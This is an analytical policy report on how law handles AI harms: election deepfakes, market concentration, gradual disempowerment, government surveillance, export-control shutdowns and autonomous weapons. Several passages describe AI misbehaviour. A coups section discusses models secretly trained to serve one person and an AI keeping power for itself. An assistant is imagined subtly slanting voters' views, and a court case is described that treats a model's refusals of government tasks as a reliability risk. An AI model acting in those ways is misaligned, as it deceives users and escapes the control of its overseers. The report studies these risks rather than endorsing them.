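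Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The law restricted speech because of its content, so California had to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge thought the state could rely more on people answering false speech with true speech, and on existing law such as defamation. The law required a label on parody, but that did not make the law constitutional. In Kohls's video, text of the required size would have filled the whole screen.

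AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Section 230 of a 1996 federal law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, and the judge held that California could not override it. A state that wants platforms to remove election deepfakes therefore faces a second obstacle, even if it defines deception narrowly.

Other challenges have turned on procedure. In Minnesota, a federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend a similar law. Kohls could not show that it threatened his parodies, and a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long. The judge did not rule that the law was constitutional. (She also threw out an expert's statement in support of it, because ChatGPT had invented some of the sources.)

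Narrower laws have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A false polling date is easy to check, and a state can ban it without taking a view on any candidate.

Legal results can be uncertain even in a clear case, such as the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind them $6 million under rules against falsified caller identification, which are not specific to AI. But in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Both results came long after the primary, and although a court can punish someone for a fake, it can rarely stop one that appears two days before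 a vote.

### The Munich accord

Companies can act faster than courts, and the First Amendment does not bind them. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections, and others joined later. They promised to work on provenance marking, look for deceptive content on their services, respond to it and tell the public about their efforts.

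The Brennan Center for Justice reviewed the accord in early 2025 and credited companies with some new measures, but found little accountability. The accord included no common targets or independent checks, so outsiders could not tell how well the signatories had kept their promises.

Indicator's audits come closer to an independent check, although they began after the accord's election year. The owners of Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube had all signed the accord, yet those platforms missed much of the AI content that Indicator posted. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's transparency law, told Indicator that the results proved such voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has a stake in that conclusion, but the figures suggest that companies make slow progress when their promises have no deadline or test.

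### Persuasion by an assistant the user chose

Suppose a voter spends several weeks asking an AI assistant about a referendum on closing a local hospital. Everything the assistant writes is accurate, but it usually begins with the arguments for closure and gives them more space because of how its developer trained it. Nobody paid for this slant or intended to deceive anyone. By polling day the voter supports closure, and so do many neighbours who used the same assistant.

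Article 50 requires the assistant to identify itself as AI, but the voter already knows it is one. The duty to label text covers only published text, not private answers. Deepfake laws do not apply because the assistant has not imitated anyone. The Munich accord covered forged audio, images and video, as well as false information about how to vote, none of which appeared in this conversation.

The DSA may now cover such conversations when they take place on ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web in response to users' questions, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that this figure counts monthly users in the EU and is more than three times the threshold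 for designation. Around the turn of the year, OpenAI will have to start assessing and reducing the service's risks, including those to elections and fundamental rights.

ChatGPT's designation under the DSA narrows the scope gap but does not close it. Assistants below the threshold remain outside the DSA's systemic risk duties, and the Commission has yet to show how it will apply rules written for search engines to conversations with an assistant. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions to remain open until supervision is under way. Because the law does not define a balanced answer, OpenAI will also have to decide what counts as slant.

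### What would show that a measure works

Researchers could test marking by repeating Indicator's March audit now that the EU's transition period has ended, and again when California's duties on platforms begin. They should also post real photographs, to detect platforms that label every image whether or not it is AI-generated. If labelling rises after 2027 in California but not in Europe, that would suggest lawmakers need to regulate platforms as well as AI generators.

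Experiments on belief should measure how much more often people believe true items than false ones. A label works if it increases that difference. Researchers should also include unlabelled fakes, since these may become more convincing as labels spread.

Researchers could test laws on election deepfakes by comparing states that have them with states that don't. They could count unlabelled deepfakes of candidates in both groups before and after the laws took effect, and record how quickly courts or platforms dealt with each one. If the number fell equally in both groups, the laws probably made no difference.

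The DSA is harder to test because a company can write a good report about a bad service. In its first assessment of ChatGPT, OpenAI could at least state how many Europeans ask the chatbot about elections, which way its answers lean in each language, and what the company changed as a result. Researchers could then use test accounts to ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after each change. If the lean shrank and the answers stayed accurate, the duty to assess risks would have improved what millions of people read without any official deciding what was true.

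## Whether law can limit the power companies gain from AI

The companies whose AI assistants answer questions about elections also sell models to governments, and some of them pay for political campaigns. A few own most of the computers that AI runs on. Labels and risk assessments do little to limit this power, and the laws that might are mostly laws about markets.

### Where the power comes from

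An AI company needs chips, data centres, a model and a way to reach users. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that regulators should look at all of these together, because competing models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. A customer choosing among ten chatbots may therefore be relying on one of far fewer suppliers.

Google has a strong position in every layer of the AI industry. It designs chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and Android phones. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to the research group Epoch AI.

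A company's size is only part of the problem. Marciniak is most concerned about services that people cannot easily do without or replace, when they also cannot see how the company makes its decisions and have no effective way to challenge those decisions. The company's terms of service then work much like public rules, although nobody voted for them.

Governments can end up in this position too. A tax authority that has rebuilt its work around one model may have to accept a price rise. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the developer's values come with the model. This creates a less visible kind of dependence, because a government may not recognise a change in a model's default behaviour as pressure, as it would if it lost access to a payment network.

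Suppose a benefits office uses a model to write 500,000 decision letters a year. After an update, the letters still mention the right to appeal, but near the end and in less encouraging language. If the share of people who appeal falls from 4% to 3%, the office will receive 5,000 fewer appeals a year. The developer may only have wanted shorter letters, and no minister decided that fewer people should appeal.

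### The argument about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone setting out to take it.

Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and customers have money mainly because they work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator has to consider whether the police will obey.

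AI could remove governments' need for their citizens' work and taxes. If machines did most of the work, households would no longer get most of their money from wages, and a government could raise its revenue from a few AI companies instead of millions of workers. People could still vote, but politicians would risk less by ignoring them, because a strike or a refusal to pay tax would no longer cause much disruption.

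Companies can gain power from AI through many separate decisions, none of which has to look like a seizure of power. A firm replaces staff with AI because its rivals have lower costs, and a ministry automates its casework because the queue is long. Each decision may be lawful and sensible, but together they can cause aggregate harm.

The effects could then reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend more to persuade politicians and the public to allow more of it. A remedy such as taxing AI profits to support people without jobs could also backfire, because it would make those people more dependent on the state and the state less dependent on them. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) similarly treats concentrated wealth and power as one of several AI harms that could worsen one another, even if no single company or country came to dominate.

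In the milder version of this future, people are richer than today but decide very little. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still own the capital by default, so the income would go to them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. Davidson can imagine everyone losing power even if developers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by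 misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it strengthens the case about company power. Most people own little capital. A wage earner who loses their savings can earn more, but someone living on dividends or state payments depends on courts and governments to keep the money coming.

Davidson also argues that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. That works only if they still have enough influence when they notice the problem. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the example of oil states to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

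The paper overstates the comparison by saying that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of either country. There is better evidence that oil money tends to make governments less accountable. Norway is an exception, probably because it already had a strong parliament, courts and tax system when it found oil. If so, that is a reason to strengthen institutions early.

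A third objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised resistance. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI-funded political groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties in 2026. But voters and workers resisted while the economy still needed them, so this cannot show how well resistance would work once the economy no longer needed them.

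### Who owns the computers and who leads the market

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data do not cover every owner. They also measure ownership rather than use, and cloud companies rent much of their capacity to others, including rivals.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. The large share left for everyone else may shrink. If, hypothetically, the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Once they had used up the spare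 capacity, they could keep growing that fast only if the whole industry's investment grew at a rate that today's economy could not support.

The market for models is also concentrated, but its leaders change. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that three companies received 88% of business spending on language models: Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share had been about half two years earlier, and a company with a secure monopoly does not usually lose share so quickly.

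Falling prices also suggest real competition. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Open-weight models help keep prices down. Their developers publish the weights, so a buyer who dislikes one company's terms can run a rival model elsewhere.

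The buyer of a cheap model still needs chips to run it, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026 as supply tightened. When models are cheap and chips are expensive, competition among developers shifts some bargaining power to data centre owners. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that institutions often stay with the big providers because they offer support and contractual guarantees. Several countries adapting an open-weight model together would also have to decide whose values to put into it.

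### Labour's share of income

If AI were already reducing the need for workers, workers might receive a smaller share of national income. In the US national accounts, employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to a little over half by the early 2020s.

Kulveit and colleagues say that US workers have typically received a steady 60% of income over the past century, but their measure includes part of what self-employed people earn as well as employees' pay. Most of the decline in employees' share came before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms. A low share today is therefore weak evidence that AI has reduced the need for workers.

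Tax revenue is closer to what the theory is about. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024. Some of the income tax came from investment income, but the government clearly still depended on people with jobs.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Most of the large AI donations in 2026 went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which supports more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta separately announced $65 million for state races, according to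 the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

According to an analysis of campaign finance records by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million (42%) went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly and lost his bid for Congress in June.

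The general election went worse for the industry. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs lost their biggest bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost.

Neither result shows what the money achieved, because Bores might have lost anyway and Republicans had a bad year generally. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, so the November results are a poor test of what a larger effort could do.

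The money could also influence politicians who never become targets. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that sponsoring it can attract millions of dollars in attack ads. If the legislator drops the idea, the election results won't show this influence. Voters may not notice it either, because Leading the Future planned ads on subjects such as immigration and the economy that might not mention AI.

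AI companies disagree about regulation, so their political spending partly cancels out. This limits what any one company can achieve, but it also means that companies with a stake in the outcome fund much of the campaigning on both sides.

### What competition law covers

Competition law in the EU and the United States forbids certain agreements between companies and the abuse of a dominant position, and it lets authorities challenge mergers. It does not forbid a company to be large. The EU's Digital Markets Act adds duties for gatekeepers that apply without proof of abuse. For example, a gatekeeper must let rivals connect to important features of its operating system. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

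The list of services in the EU's Digital Markets Act includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models themselves. The Act can therefore cover Gemini when Google builds it into Android or search. A company that only sells access to a model falls outside the Act unless its product counts as one of the listed services. Cloud computing is on the list, but the usual test for a gatekeeper requires 45 million monthly users in the EU, which suits app stores better than cloud services, whose direct customers are mostly businesses.

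Authorities have done most about distribution:

- **Google's contracts.** A US judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 the judge barred exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app as well as Google's search engine, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. But Google could keep its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search.
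- **WhatsApp.** In December 2025 the European Commission began to investigate terms that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend them the same month.
- **Android.** In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

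The Commission turned to cloud computing later, in November 2025, when it opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the usual thresholds. It also opened a third investigation into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing.

Partnerships are even harder to regulate. A cloud company can invest billions in an AI developer and supply its computing power without buying the developer. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

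Antitrust cases can keep a market open for newcomers, but they are slow. The US government sued Google in October 2020, and ChatGPT was released before the judge ordered remedies almost five years later.

### Why a law about markets misses political power

Competition authorities assess whether customers pay more, get worse products or have fewer alternatives, but not how much access a company has to ministers. If five AI companies each had 20% of a market and competed fiercely on price, a market analysis would show healthy competition even if all five funded the same campaign against a law.

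US law largely protects such a campaign. Companies may generally lobby together without breaking competition law, even if they hope to harm a rival, under a doctrine that began with the 1961 Supreme Court case *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr*. Since *Citizens United* (2010), the government has also been unable to limit companies' independent spending on elections. Disclosure rules remain, but money can be hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke the rules.

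Competition might even speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If twenty companies sold excellent AI workers at low prices, employers would have more reason to replace people than if a single company charged a high price. A competition authority could fully achieve its aims while citizens still lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

AI laws do not close this gap. The EU's Code lets companies drop concentration of power from their assessments, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that risk-based rules focus on how people use a system and give too little attention to who controls what underlies it. Political influence that a company gains without abusing market power is therefore largely a scope gap, whereas slow enforcement against such abuse is an effectiveness gap.

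### Five remedies

| Remedy | How it would reduce a company's power | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separating businesses | A cloud company could not also own a leading model or the platform that distributes it | The separate companies could still be powerful, and developers might lose the funding they need to compete |
| Public computing power | Universities and public bodies could build and test models without a large company's permission | It is very expensive at the scale of the leading companies |
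| Diverse procurement | A public body could move its work to another supplier | Rival models may run on the same cloud |
| Collective bargaining over data | Writers, publishers and researchers could demand payment and conditions together | Higher costs could hurt small AI developers most |
| Wider ownership | More people would share the profits | Small shareholders get income but little control |

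Separation would be the most disruptive option. It could stop a company from using its search engine or phones to promote its own AI model. But Google's and Amazon's chips are among the main alternatives to Nvidia's, and the two companies' cloud businesses help pay for those chips, so splitting the companies carelessly might strengthen Nvidia.

Public computing programmes would struggle to match the industry's scale. Epoch AI expects the industry's spending on chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, so a public programme of $10 billion would be about 1% of that. This is enough for independent researchers to test companies' claims, but not enough to compete with the companies. The programme would probably also have to buy its chips from the usual suppliers.

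Procurement looks like the best place to start, since a government can change how it buys software without breaking up a company. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to use several providers, keep their data portable and be able to switch models without rebuilding their systems. For example, a contract could require a benefits office to use a second model for 10% of its letters. Staff would then notice if one model's letters produced fewer appeals, and they would know how to use the alternative. The office would have to pay for two systems, and it should check that the two do not depend on the same data centre.

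Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that information is cheap to copy, so people who produce it struggle to get paid unless they can control access. One local newspaper has little bargaining power, because a developer can do without its articles. A thousand newspapers together could bargain for money, limits on how the developer uses their work, or reports on that use. But competitors who agree on a price may break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create exemptions. They doubt that regulation alone would work, partly because AI companies have so much political influence, but that influence could also block the exemptions.

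Wider ownership of AI companies would do more to share their income than to limit their power. If a public fund owned 5% of a company worth $2 trillion, its $100 billion stake would be worth about $300 per American, and a 4% return would pay each person $12 a year. A much larger fund could pay more. But if the fund's managers answered to the government, the government would gain influence over the company, and if nobody voted the fund's shares, the company's executives would keep that influence.

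A tax on AI use has a similar limit. It could replace income that people lose, but it would make the government's budget depend on AI companies, which is part of the concern behind the comparison with oil states. The law could reduce this problem by giving citizens a right to the money, so that ministers could not easily withhold it.

### Telling lasting power from a temporary lead

New industries often begin with a few leaders that later lose their position. Several measurements over the next five years would help show whether AI is different.

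The most useful evidence about the market would be whether new developers can reach the frontier without money or computing power from any of the five biggest owners. If several do, today's concentration is probably temporary. It will look much more permanent if none does and the five companies' share stays above 70% after the rush to build data centres slows. Prices would also help to distinguish the two cases, because in a competitive market a fall in the cost of running models should lower prices for customers instead of turning into lasting profit.

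Governments could test how dependent they are on a supplier by moving one real service to another supplier each year and publishing how long the move took and what it cost. Until someone has switched, contract terms that guarantee easy switching are little evidence that it is easy in practice.

To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems. Researchers could also compare labour's share of income in industries that adopted AI early with its share in similar industries that adopted it late. If labour's share fell equally in both, AI is probably not the main cause.

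To measure the political influence of AI groups, researchers could record which AI bills legislators introduce, weaken or abandon, and compare places where the groups spent heavily with similar places where they did not. If legislators abandoned more bills in the places with heavy spending, even when the groups' candidates lost, that would be evidence of influence that election results cannot show.

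## Whether law can limit governments' use of AI

A government can often write itself an exception to a law it dislikes, while a company has to persuade someone else to change the law. A government also commands the police and decides which of its files are secret. Law can still restrain a government when separate parts of the state check one another, as when a court overrules a minister or a legislature withholds money. An older check is that a government needs thousands of people to carry out its orders, and AI could weaken it.

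### Exclusions for armies and intelligence agencies

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor. EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments insisted on keeping it that way.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act applies if a ministry buys one face-recognition system for both its intelligence service and its ordinary police, or if an army lends a military system to the police, even temporarily. It also covers a general-purpose model that is sold to businesses as well as to an army. The developer must still assess the model, but nobody has to assess what the army does with it.

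A government that wants a national security exemption is usually the first to decide whether it applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2020, in a case about telephone and internet records, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Judges could apply the same reasoning to a government's AI system, but someone would first have to discover the system and bring a case.

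The Council of Europe convention has a similar gap. Its parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence.

Soldiers and intelligence officers are still bound by constitutions and human rights treaties. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow police had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using face recognition to find and arrest him. But Russia had left the Council of Europe the year before, and the court had no way to make it comply.

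### Seizing power with fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will gradually stop needing their citizens. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster danger, in which a small group uses AI to take power illegally. People attempting a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

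Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of government replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader even when the law forbids it.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build a model trains it to serve them covertly, and the armed forces then adopt it without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

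A coup by machines alone is unlikely for now, because software cannot occupy a television station and robots cannot yet replace infantry. But a leader already in office may need less force if AI can do the work of tax inspectors, censors and election officials who resign.

Courts, opposition parties and rival companies will also have AI and could use it to detect a plot. This is a good safeguard against exclusive access but a weaker one against secret loyalty, because several institutions might unknowingly rely on the same compromised model.

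Plotters would also have to trust the AI, because a system able to seize a country for its user might keep power for itself or refuse to help. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might try anyway, and people could then lose control to the AI as well.

No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on what AI might become able to do. This uncertainty favours precautions that are easy to adopt. Keeping a record of who gives orders to a military AI system takes little effort. Letting outside experts test the system for hidden loyalties is also a small burden, at least compared with delaying its use for years.

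### Surveillance with fewer staff

The cost of employing people to watch others has limited government surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full time to watch a population of about 16 million. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes a week to review one person's messages and movements. Reviewing a city of a million people would take 500,000 hours a week, or about 12,500 analysts working 40-hour weeks. If AI can do most of that work, people will have to rely on the law for the protection that cost used to provide.

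The AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025. Nobody may build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may not judge how likely someone is to commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Using biometric data to infer someone's political opinions or religion is also illegal.

Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

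The word "live" leaves a large gap, because police can film a demonstration and compare the faces with a database the next day. The Act treats this as a high-risk use, and the rules for such uses will not apply until December 2027. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that restricted Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Civil-liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, but whether it did depended partly on how quickly the software compared the faces.

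US law sets fewer limits. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a person's phone location records from the phone company. But government agencies also buy location data from commercial brokers and maintain that they need no warrant to do so. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to end the practice, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress has also not passed a general law on police use of face recognition. An agency could therefore use AI to search purchased records on millions of people without clearly breaking any statute.

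### A supplier's limits on the Pentagon

These gaps help explain why Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over the phrase "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account, in which the department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and six months later insisted on being able to use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

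In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. No US company had publicly received this label before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's speech about AI safety. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

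The government argues that voters can remove a president but not a company's board, so a supplier that could decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out would have a private veto over national defence. The appeals court's majority also thought officials could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", since Claude had already refused some tasks that government users requested. On this reading, the law concerns what a supplier does to a system, regardless of the supplier's motive.

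Anthropic's supporters can reply that a promise to act lawfully offers little protection where the law has not caught up with the technology. A company may also know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, and can reasonably refuse to sell it for uses in which mistakes kill people. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant the statute to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, which seemed to her different from an American company openly building restrictions into its product.

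The government can reasonably decline to buy a product on the seller's terms, but it has a much weaker case for labelling the seller a security threat, because the label also affects the seller's business with other companies, and every other supplier will notice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

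This also complicates the advice that public bodies should use several AI suppliers. A government that can switch easily can also replace a company that refuses to help with surveillance, so the refusal limits the government only until it finds another supplier.

### How the White House came to control releases

The US government has also gained power over which models the public can use. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify,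 using classified tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the flaw in the safeguards could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

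Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and restrict Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated these conditions in private. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

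In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress calls this arrangement de facto licensing because companies have reason to fear an export order if they don't ask permission, even though no statute requires them to ask.

The scheme remains secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials withheld key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still do not know which models the scheme covers or who has seen its terms. Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner's earlier article gives the example of a government secretly giving only one political party early access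 to a new model before an election.

The power has limits, but they are uncertain:

- **Using a model may not be an export.** Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question to Fable never sees its weights or code, so nothing controlled has changed hands. Commerce could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions.
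- **Congress has treated remote access as a gap.** In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use US technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered them.
- **Released open models are out of reach.** The secret framework says it does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

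Courts have had little chance to clarify any of this. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but access returned eight days later. Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

There is a reasonable case for letting a government act quickly, because a public consultation lasting months would be far too slow if a model helped people build cyberweapons. Conner accepts that another administration might have taken the same action. Only days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a power to block dangerous models. But nobody outside the government can tell what standard a model has to meet. An emergency power that carried a right of appeal and expired after 30 days unless officials published their reasons would be almost as fast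 and much harder to abuse.

### Weapons that choose their targets

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

On 21 November 2026, parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. They have not yet settled which weapons to ban and which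 only to restrict. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Supporters are numerous enough to start separate talks. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. States used separate talks to negotiate the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which many countries joined but the United States, Russia and China did not.

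Even a strong treaty might miss one of the most important military uses of AI. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, Palantir's Maven software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

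Until it does, nobody outside can say how much AI contributed, but the pace of the campaign still matters. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work equally around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target to check whether a building had become a school. A person may have approved every strike, in which case a treaty on weapons that attack without approval would not apply. Rules on how long officers must spend checking a target, and how recent their information must be, would do more to prevent such a mistake.

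### Safeguards that could bind a government

| Safeguard | What it can do | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Strike down unlawful orders | Split over Anthropic; too slow for the Fable order |
| Legislatures | Set limits, control money, demand documents | Strong after past surveillance scandals; little binding law on government AI yet |
| Procurement terms | Make limits a condition of the contract | Anthropic lost its defence business over two limits |
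| Duties on AI systems to refuse unlawful orders | Replace some of the refusals that soldiers and officials used to supply | Almost untested in law |

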